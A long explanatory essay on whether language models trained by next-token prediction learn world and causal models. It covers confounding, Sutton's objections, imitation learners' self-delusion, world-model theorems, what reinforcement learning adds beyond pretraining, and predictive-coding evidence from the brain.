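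A trial that assigns the drug by tossing a coin would find these rates, because the coin doesn't depend on how ill anyone is.

Adding severity to the records helps only if one also knows that severity comes before the treatment. A second hospital could have exactly the same numbers, but with the extra column recording a fever that the drug often causes, so that the drug really does lower recovery there from 80.5 to 63.5 per cent. A perfect predictor would learn identical probabilities from both hospitals, although the right decision is different in each. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a theorem that observational data are almost always insufficient to determine the effects of every intervention.

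*CausalNTP* (2026) tests in artificial worlds whether word order could supply the missing information, if writers mention causes before effects. Neither causal order nor shuffled order was enough to make plain next-token prediction rely on causes, and models trained on either order did worse when used with a different one.

### Sutton's objection

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that language models learn from the wrong kind of data. He said they predict what a person would say, whereas a world model would predict what will happen. Their training data have the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". Sutton thinks knowledge is about what follows from an action, as in a transition model, so an agent can test it by acting and looking at the result.

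Sutton also said that events don't surprise a language model in any meaningful sense, because the model doesn't change when a user's reply is unexpected. He objected that it learns from examples of what to output, which ordinary life doesn't provide. For instance, an infant has no examples of how to move its eyes.

Patel replied that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. He added that models abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem. His main point was that next-token training means predicting and then adjusting after a surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. When Patel offered school as an example of human training data, Sutton called it a late exception and said nobody should base a theory of learning on it.

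The two were partly talking about different phases when they discussed surprise. During pretraining, unexpected tokens change the model's weights. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, as Sutton said, but the model's predictions still adapt to new information within a conversation.

Sutton's contrast between what people say and what the world does is weaker, because text contains both. In the record of a computer session, someone types a command and the computer's output follows, so the next tokens are the result of an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model built to simulate software agents' environments by predicting the next state. But it notes that these environments had lacked a general-purpose world model, because research on language-model agents had focused almost entirely on choosing actions. A model trained on text that records many consequences can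 still fail to predict them reliably.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepted that developers don't specifically train language models to predict how their own actions will affect the world. He argued that a model of people is still a good starting point for learning from real outcomes. The Go program AlphaGo started by learning from human games. AlphaZero used none and played better, but both were superhuman. Patel thought that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming likewise needed a model that had first learned from human text. He conceded that language models don't keep learning while in use, learn very inefficiently, and depend on a limited supply of human data.

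Patel considered it largely a semantic question whether to call this starting point a world model. He wrote that if a model can teach biology and history well, refusing to call it a world model defines the term by how a model was trained rather than by what it can do. But the distinction has practical consequences in the drug example, where an accurate model of what doctors record leads to the opposite decision from an accurate model of what the drug does.

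Sutton has since repeated and extended his position. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he described OaK, a design in which an agent sets itself problems, learns skills that solve them, and stores its knowledge in a transition model of what those skills achieve. He acknowledged that he couldn't yet show a large-scale example, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In Shanghai that July, he said the word "model" should be reserved for a transition model that can answer questions such as "Will I be happy if I take this job?", as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He called the idea of world models as low-level physics simulators extremely narrow, so his criticism also applies to much video research.

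The same month, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to develop agents that keep learning. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports his view that generative models can't make real discoveries because they can't evaluate their own outputs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he praised language models as a scientific breakthrough but put fluent language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also said that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, apart from perhaps some odd counterexample, but MuZero and LeWorldModel both do. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend.

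### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't reason about actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this argument and reply that learning passively is different from learning only from observations. A passive learner can still read the results of experiments that others ran. For example, if a journal reports that a trial assigned a drug by coin toss, and that 77.5 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 62.5 per cent without it, a text predictor can learn that the drug works.

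*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of statements about interventions. Language models learn the patterns in these statements, which match real causes because the writers understood those causes. This makes the models useful, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody has yet investigated. It also fits Sutton's description of the models as imitating people who have a model of the world.

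Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested whether a passive learner could learn how to experiment, as well as what experiments had found. They created systems of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A transformer that never acted during training learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens.

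D never influenced E in the training systems, even indirectly, but it lay on the most important path to E in the test systems. The transformer now carried out its own experiments, discovered the new connection, and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than simpler strategies did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The transformer did much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation of the same systems.

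In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The transformer learned to test exactly those five, including in combinations the expert had never tested in the training data.

The researchers also gave a text game to the language model Chinchilla, which had received no post-training. Each round begins with three identical objects, such as white striped squares. The player changes the colour, shape or texture of one object, chooses it, and learns whether this earns a reward. Only one property determines the reward in each game. After three of these experiments, the player faces three objects, one with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture, and must choose one.

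Chinchilla's prompt contained four worked games in which only two of the three properties were ever rewarded. The model could then play correctly when the third was rewarded, but only if the worked games included explanations or written reasoning. The expert in these games always tested colour, then shape, then texture, and this fixed order was important for success. Chinchilla could therefore copy the experiments, but it had to infer what an unfamiliar result meant.

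These experiments counter the strongest form of Pearl's argument, because they show that a learner that never acted in training can acquire a general way to discover causes. But the learner had watched an expert run experiments, and it had to run its own to learn about a new system. The systems were also small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that receive some active training to acquire more robust strategies.

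Ordinary text mixes experiments with misleading observations, and a predictor may rely on the observations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds and tested them on 50 worlds in which a hidden confounder reversed the apparent effect of one variable, X, on another. Each prompt contained four records from a world, and the model had to predict what would happen if someone set X to a given value. Each row of the table shows how often a separately trained model predicted the right direction.

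| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The failures in the top row are understandable, because a few observations can't reveal a hidden confounder. The middle row is more worrying, because two of the four records came from interventions and pointed to the answer. When Xun deleted the observations from that model's prompt, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations overrode them. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training didn't help when the prompt contained only observations. These models had only about 26 million weights, but Xun found a similar contrast between mixed and purely interventional prompts in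 models with 930 million.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A predictor that begins to act can also mislead itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

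Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. Now suppose that a model trained on the records chooses a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box with a probability of one half. If it picks box 1 and then treats that choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain of finding the prize:

P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

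The location of the prize is a confounder, like severity in the drug example, because it determines both the expert's choice and what is in the chosen box. The model's own choice doesn't depend on the location, so it isn't evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. If a frog then appears, the model has no example to follow, because the expert never found one.

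They illustrate the same problem with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. A restaurant worker who says this has usually read the menu, so the statement is good evidence that cheeseburgers are available. A chatbot's guess is no evidence of that, but a pure predictor continues from it as though a well-informed person had written it.

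The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. After choosing box 1, the model should still assign equal probability to both locations. Only the contents of the box should change these probabilities, so if the model finds a frog, it should infer that the prize is in box 2. To do this, it must distinguish its own outputs from outside inputs and have information about which hidden facts influenced the expert. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a model to make this distinction, but their method needs an expert available during training, and a fixed collection of records isn't enough.

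The problem disappears if the model has the information the expert used. If a note on the table shows where the prize is, imitating the expert works perfectly. The same is true of a chatbot with the menu in its prompt, so the problem is less serious in many practical uses.

Randomly chosen actions also avoid the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded a car that steered at random, so no hidden knowledge influenced its movements. A predictor trained on such recordings can learn what each action does, even though it only watches. Most human text is different, because people usually have reasons for what they do and often don't write them down.

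### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked what a system must know if it can already act well. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent which can achieve enough different multi-step goals must contain a transition model. They also show how to extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent must first press one of two buttons. After pressing the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, and after pressing the right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A good agent will press the right button when k is 20 and the left button when k is 90. It will switch at about 70, so anyone who varies k and watches which button it presses can estimate how often the door opens. Repeating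 this for every action in every state reveals the whole transition model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the proof includes a limit on the error:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability, n is the number of stages in the longest goals, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. The door example has 201 stages, one for the button and two for each push. If the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, δ is 0.1, and the estimate of p will be within 5 percentage points. The agent can still be badly wrong about the relative frequency of very rare events.

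Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions of the proof, but the extracted model was still accurate on average.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and doesn't act randomly, and that the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act randomly, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

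Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. This doesn't show that a next-token predictor can do without a transition model, because a predictor has to output probabilities, which can include the probability of each result, while the agent only has to pick an action. Next-token training can also reward a model for keeping information about the more distant future, as the belief-state experiments showed.

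In the earlier theorem, Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in the world must have learned an approximate causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge those patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease causes the symptoms. The proof covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that don't alter the relevant part of the world, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

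Adapting to changes requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world. If two things always change together after an action, an agent can plan around both without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know which causes which only when something breaks the connection between them.

Both theorems infer a model from competence, so they don't show that any particular kind of training produces either. If a language model without post-training could reliably pursue long goals in an unfamiliar environment, it would have to contain a transition model of that environment under the theorem's assumptions, regardless of Sutton's objections to its training. But low loss on text doesn't guarantee that ability. The taxi networks predicted the next turn very accurately, yet failed after a few detours. The theorems are also about the information contained in an agent's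 behaviour, and don't show whether the agent uses a model to plan.

Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. A predictor trained only on the hospital's records can't learn whether the drug works, however large it is and however long it trains, but one also trained on reports of randomised trials might.

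## Separating what prediction contributes from what later training adds

Today's leading systems learn from graded attempts at tasks as well as from records and reports, and in use they can run programs and look things up. Their achievements therefore can't show what prediction does by itself.

A mathematical result from September 2026 shows the difficulty. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. An OpenAI system proved that they do, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, all running on an internal model, that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The proof came about 88 hours after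 the first agents started. Staff had suggested different forms of the answer to different groups of agents, given them the solution to an easier problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean.

OpenAI says that the internal model had been in training since 28 August and that a further trained version replaced it during the work, but it doesn't say what the training consisted of. For the released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together. An earlier OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 without code or internet access, which shows that hard mathematics doesn't require tools. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI credited advances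 in reinforcement learning and a large amount of computation while the model was answering, so this result doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning either.

### How a grade changes a model

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers starts from a pretrained model, often one that has also trained on example solutions. The model receives a problem and writes several solutions, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program then grades each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming tasks, it runs the code against tests.

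Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The average grade is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, usually also rescales the differences. The updated model then attempts more problems.

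The push on each token is the pretraining push multiplied by the difference in grade. For a token with a probability of 1/4, the pretraining push is 3/4. This becomes 0.75 × 3/4, or about 0.56, in a right solution, and −0.25 × 3/4, or about −0.19, in a wrong one.

Later training that grades the model's answers can reward a solution nobody has written down, because the grade doesn't depend on matching existing text. In pretraining, a correct proof counts as a poor prediction if its wording differs from the training text. During this later training, the model also trains on text containing its own mistakes, which never happens under teacher forcing.

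But a grade carries far less information. Every token of a training text corrects the model's prediction, while a grade of right or wrong gives at most one bit about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Sutskever explains in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that the final score is used to train every step, so the model learns nothing from a long task until it has produced a solution. (A value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going, could provide a signal sooner.) Training on a failed attempt makes its sound steps less likely along with the rest, and only averaging over many attempts can correct this.

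The method also requires that the model already solve the problem occasionally. If all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success in only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight. AlphaZero could start Go from random play because somebody wins every game, but random tokens almost never form a correct proof. For problems like these, something has to supply the first successes, and in current systems that is mostly pretraining, although Sutton doubts that imitating people is a good starting point.

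### New abilities or better reliability

If reinforcement learning mainly makes successes more frequent, a pretrained model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they compared models without post-training to versions trained directly by reinforcement learning.

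The versions with later training did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this well, because when the researchers read the solutions to 25 problems that a pretrained model had rarely got right, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The results were similar for programming, where a guess would have to pass every test, though those comparisons started from models that already had some post-training.

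Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new reasoning. This result favours next-token prediction because it implies that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, as Pachocki's picture suggests.

They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did let the model solve more problems, however many attempts it was allowed. This kind of distillation is itself next-token prediction on new text. But the stronger model in their comparison, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the distilled model may have learned through prediction what DeepSeek-R1 had learned through reinforcement learning.

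*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) suggests why training might make a model lose solutions. It treats a model as choosing among strategies that it uses for many different problems. Suppose a model uses method A 90 per cent of the time and method B 10 per cent. Method A solves 80 problems out of 100, and method B solves 10 of the other 20. The model averages 73 on one attempt, and after 100 attempts it has almost certainly solved all 90. Training that eliminates method B raises the average on one attempt to 80 but lowers the total after 100 attempts to 80.

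In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) found that the loss is smaller and less general than this suggests. Yang re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported lead with few attempts and a deficit with many, and that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted comparisons. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one pretrained and distilled model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

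With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their starting versions once allowed somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts per problem. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. In the smaller models, the effect of reinforcement learning varied greatly between problems that had been equally difficult. One starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Hard problems became easier on average, but the smaller models fell behind because they now kept giving the same wrong answer on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems they had previously been able to solve.

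Other comparisons from 2026 point in different directions:

| Source | Attempts per problem | Solved before reinforcement learning (%) | Solved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* (2026) | 64 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| *AuXSpec* (2026) | 256 | 85.7 | 96.3 |

The model in the second row wrote formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 33 problems that its starting version never solved in 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting version had solved. This is hard to describe as the model only becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve. But the starting version had already trained on examples of the task, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to pretraining and that task training combined.

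Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains in single-attempt accuracy that 20 models made from reinforcement learning into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, minus any problems lost in the same way, was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. All 20 starting models could already reason at length, mostly because of distillation, so the study measures what further reinforcement learning adds to such models and gives little evidence about how they first learned to reason.

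Outside help can change the results of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised scores at both 1 and 256 attempts. The guidance supplied successes that the model wouldn't have found by itself.

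The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, though there are exceptions in other areas. This evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Sutskever told Patel that companies reportedly use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so results from short training runs may not hold for their models.

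What prediction contributes is harder to separate from what later training adds when tasks are long. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct errors completes a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The less reliable model could already do each step, but it had practically no chance of finishing the proof. A gain in reliability could therefore account for much of a result like the one on Navier–Stokes, even though the model would have been unable to produce it from pretraining alone.

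### Better models of a Rubik's Cube

If reinforcement learning builds on what earlier training supplied, starting with a better world model should lead to larger gains. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using small transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. The input lists the colours of a scrambled cube's squares, and the model has to continue with the shortest series of moves that solves it. The sequence leaves out the positions between moves, as the Othello records do.

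One group of models learned only to predict the next move. Before learning to predict solutions, a second group learned to output the colour of every square on the cube after a series of random moves. A third group learned to output both moves and colours from the same solutions. The extra training improved the models' representation of the cube's state. Linear probes recovered the colours more accurately, and when the researchers edited that representation, the models more often chose a move that suited the edited cube.

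The researchers then trained each model with reinforcement learning on new cubes, rewarding it for solving them. For comparison, they continued the original training on the same cubes instead. The table shows the percentage of standard 3×3×3 cubes solved.

| Earlier training | Before the new cubes | After more of the same training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
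| Colours, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Reinforcement learning added about 2 points to the models trained only on moves and about 4 to the others. Most of the final difference between the two groups existed before reinforcement learning began.

The effect was larger on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, where Gupta and colleagues held the later phases fixed and varied only the amount of training on colours. A model with no training on colours solved about 0.01 per cent of cubes both before and after reinforcement learning, presumably because it had almost no successes to learn from. In the model with the most, reinforcement learning raised the score from 12.9 to 37.7 per cent. Across 41 such models, the correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80. For the larger cube it was only 0.35, but it rose to 0.84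 when the researchers left out the models with the weakest representations.

Models trained more on colours had also had more training overall, which may explain part of these correlations. It can't explain the last row of the table, because those models learned from the same cubes and solutions as the first group. The experiment shows that a better representation helps later learning, and that predicting moves alone produced a poorer one. It doesn't show that next-token prediction produced the better representation, because the models in the last row received the correct colours as extra answers.

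*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using artificial reasoning tasks. Models could apply their reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of those contexts. Adding mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning, improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation. Because the phases depend on each other, no fixed share of a finished system's ability comes from prediction.

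### Testing prediction by itself

A clean test would need a model whose training data are fully known. Developers may include worked solutions and sample conversations in the last part of pretraining, and recent web pages contain much text written by chatbots. A model trained only to predict text can therefore still have learned from the output of other models that were trained with reinforcement learning. Excluding such material, or using only text from before chatbots became common, would remove most of this influence.

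The test must also suit a model that has never learned to answer questions. In the OLMo 2 comparison, post-training greatly improved direct answers about where objects were, but not the probabilities the models gave to the right locations. Comparing probabilities, or putting a few worked examples in the prompt, would avoid mistaking poor answering for missing knowledge. A test that uses repeated attempts needs generous token limits and many new problems. Chen Yang found that adding problems increases statistical power far more than adding attempts.

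Probes and activation edits could then show what changes inside a model. The taxi network trained on shortest paths would be a good subject because it encodes few of Manhattan's intersections reliably and fails after a few detours. Researchers could use reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching its destination despite detours, then probe for the intersections again. If the network encoded many more of them, and editing those encodings redirected the taxi, reinforcement learning would have added a map that prediction had not produced. If the network handled detours but its map stayed as poor as before, it would have learned to recover from mistakes without a better model of the city.

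## Whether people learn by predicting

People who defend next-token prediction sometimes reply that the human brain learns the same way. If it does, calling a language model "just a predictor" is a weak objection, because the description would fit people too. Sutton rejects the comparison, since he thinks people and animals learn from the results of their own actions. The comparison relies on a neuroscience theory called predictive coding or predictive processing.

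### Prediction errors in the brain

The theory describes the brain as a series of levels. In vision, the lowest levels respond to small details such as edges, and higher levels combine information from a wider area. Each level predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level compares this prediction with its actual activity and passes up only the difference, the prediction error. The higher level uses the error to correct its estimate of what is there, then predicts again. According to the theory, this rapid cycle is how people perceive, and learning is a much slower process in which the same errors change the connections between brain cells, making later predictions more accurate.

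A computer model from 1999 showed how the theory could explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but much less to a longer one that extends beyond the small area the cell covers. The modellers trained a network based on the theory on patches of five photographs. Lines in photographs usually continue, so the network's higher level, which covered a wider area, learned to predict long ones. A long line therefore left almost no error, while a short line left a large one. When the line was long, 28 of the 32 simulated cells that carried the error lost more than half of their response. Only five did after the modellers cut off the predictions from the higher level.

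Other researchers have suggested that these cells detect corners, curves or the ends of lines, so the model's success doesn't prove the theory. The model also predicted one part of a still picture from the rest. A brain that works this way is always making predictions, but not necessarily about what will happen next.

### Alexander's comparison of people and models

The blogger Scott Alexander builds on predictive coding in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that people who dismiss language models as next-token predictors confuse levels of description, and that humans and models are alike at each level.

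At the outermost level, evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, much as companies design AI systems for profit. Neither could specify everything in advance, so both produced something that learns. At the next level, Alexander says, the brain learns mostly by predicting the next piece of sensory data, and a language model learns by predicting the next token. This learning produces ordinary knowledge and reasoning, such as knowing that tigers pounce or carrying the one in a sum. The next level down consists of mechanisms that nobody would guess from the outside. Anthropic researchers studying how Claude decides where to end a line of text found that it represents the character count as a twisted curve in six dimensions. Alexander found a similarly strange description of the brain cells that track a person's location.

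His main analogy is with evolution. Brains evolved because they helped people's ancestors reproduce, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a model that learned by predicting tokens needn't solve a sum by working out which token usually follows another.

This part of the argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. A training objective determines what a system has to get better at, but not how the system does it. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict moves, yet it computes them from an internal representation of the board.

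The claim that people are predictors at the same level is much less secure. Alexander supports it with a Wikipedia definition of predictive coding, in which the brain compares predicted signals with actual ones. That definition doesn't establish that the brain learns most of what it knows this way. He calls the likeness to next-token prediction very close but not exact. His example, which he concedes is oversimplified, is a child who learns to add because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". A child could also learn to add by counting blocks or by being shown a method.

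Three claims are easy to confuse: that people predict while they perceive, that they learn from the errors in their predictions, and that predicting what comes next is the main way they learn. Alexander's comparison depends on the third. Someone can anticipate the end of a familiar song without learning anything, and can learn a little from surprises while learning most things in other ways.

### Predicting words while listening

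People can predict words when asked to. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people read the transcript of a podcast and guessed each of its 5,113 words before seeing it. They were right 28 per cent of the time on average, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6 per cent of the time. For about half of the words, the most common human guess was also the top prediction of GPT-2, an early language model.

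It is harder to show that people predict words when they are just listening. About 400 milliseconds after someone reads or hears a word, electrodes on the scalp record a response called the N400, which is larger when the word is less expected. The larger response may mean that the brain had predicted a different word, but it could also occur without any prediction, because an unexpected word is often harder to fit into the sentence. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* (2019) concludes that the N400 probably reflects both prediction and the difficulty of fitting the word in.

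A 2005 experiment by DeLong, Urbach and Kutas seemed to separate the two. Participants read that a boy went out on a windy day to fly "an", where most people would expect "a kite". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so "an" shouldn't be harder to understand. It is surprising only to someone who has already predicted "kite", including its first sound. DeLong and colleagues found a larger response to "an". Rabagliati, Gambi and Pickering (2016), in *Learning to predict or predicting to learn?*, relied on this result as evidence that adults predict the sounds of words as well as their meanings.

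In 2018, Mante Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories. They again found larger responses to unexpected nouns, but not to unexpected articles. People may still sometimes predict words, but this result removes the best-known evidence that they routinely predict them down to the sound, which matters for some theories of how children learn.

Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs that the brain predicts a word before hearing it. They recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy who listened to the same podcast. They represented each word as a list of numbers roughly capturing its meaning, and looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that matched the brain's activity at a given moment. The numbers for a word matched the activity significantly better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the listener heard it. When GPT-2's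 top guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the guessed word, and the activity afterwards matched the spoken word. They concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

This result can appear even if the brain predicts nothing. When a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes", the brain responds to "Sherlock" before "Holmes" begins. A researcher who knows that the second word is "Holmes" can infer that the first was probably "Sherlock", and so can partly reconstruct the brain's response to it. The numbers for "Holmes" will therefore match brain activity from before "Holmes" began.

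*Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes how researchers at the Donders Institute and two other universities tested this explanation by applying the same analysis to things that cannot predict, such as the recorded sound of the speech. The numbers for a word matched the sound that came before it, and in natural speech the match was closer when the word was predictable. Removing the information that each word shared with the one before it didn't eliminate the effect. The wrong guesses may have the same explanation, because GPT-2 derived them from the preceding words.

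The podcast recordings contain further evidence against Goldstein and colleagues' interpretation. If the brain activates a word early, brain activity before the word should resemble activity just after it. But when the analysts fitted a formula to the response 300 milliseconds after a word and applied it to activity before the word, it worked only for a short period immediately before the word began. Even that overlap disappeared when they removed correlations between earlier and later brain activity. This test excludes only one form of prediction, because the brain might represent a predicted word differently from a word it has heard.

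Claims about longer forecasts face a similar problem. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) compared a language model's activations with brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. The activations matched the scans better after the researchers added information about upcoming words. But these scans average activity over more than a second, during which a listener hears several words. In faster recordings, adding the next word did not improve the match until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the listener was usually already hearing the next one. Adding the previous word helped immediately, so the brain was evidently still processing what it had heard.

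### Why language models match brain recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or hearing sentences and stories. They gave the models the same text and tested how well weighted sums of each model's activations could match the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

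The best model, a large version of GPT-2, explained nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in two of the three sets of recordings. But these two sets are very noisy, and Schrimpf and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would reach correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17 with them. On the third set, GPT-2 reached 32 per cent of the corresponding limit. Models with random weights also scored well above chance, so part of the match comes from a model's design rather than from what it learned by predicting.

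Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation for the match. A model that predicts words well has to pick up grammar, topic and much else, and these features are useful for almost any task involving language. The brain may use similar features for purposes other than prediction. Antonello and Huth compared 97 sets of features, taken from language models, translation systems and other programs, with brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. The table shows how strongly each property of the features correlated with their match to the brain.

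| Property of the features | Correlation with match to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other sets of features | 0.86 |
| Predicting features from an English-to-German translation system | 0.78 |

The correlation in the first row does not show that the brain's goal is to predict words. The same inference from the last row would suggest that its goal is to translate English into German, though none of the five people spoke fluent German.

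Antonello and Huth also compared the layers inside GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through and then fell sharply. In the smaller of two versions, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing about the brain scans that the ninth didn't. This is a problem for the idea that the brain represents its guess about the next word in the way GPT-2 does, but less of a problem for the idea that people learned language by predicting, because GPT-2's middle layers also came from training on prediction. Antonello and Huth say that their results aren't evidence against predictive coding, but they complain that a version of the theory in which prediction shapes the brain without showing up in its activity makes few testable claims.

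Neuroscientists still use the theory. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, describes language comprehension in the brain as predictive coding across many levels. The brain comparisons fit that view, but they would probably look much the same if it were wrong.

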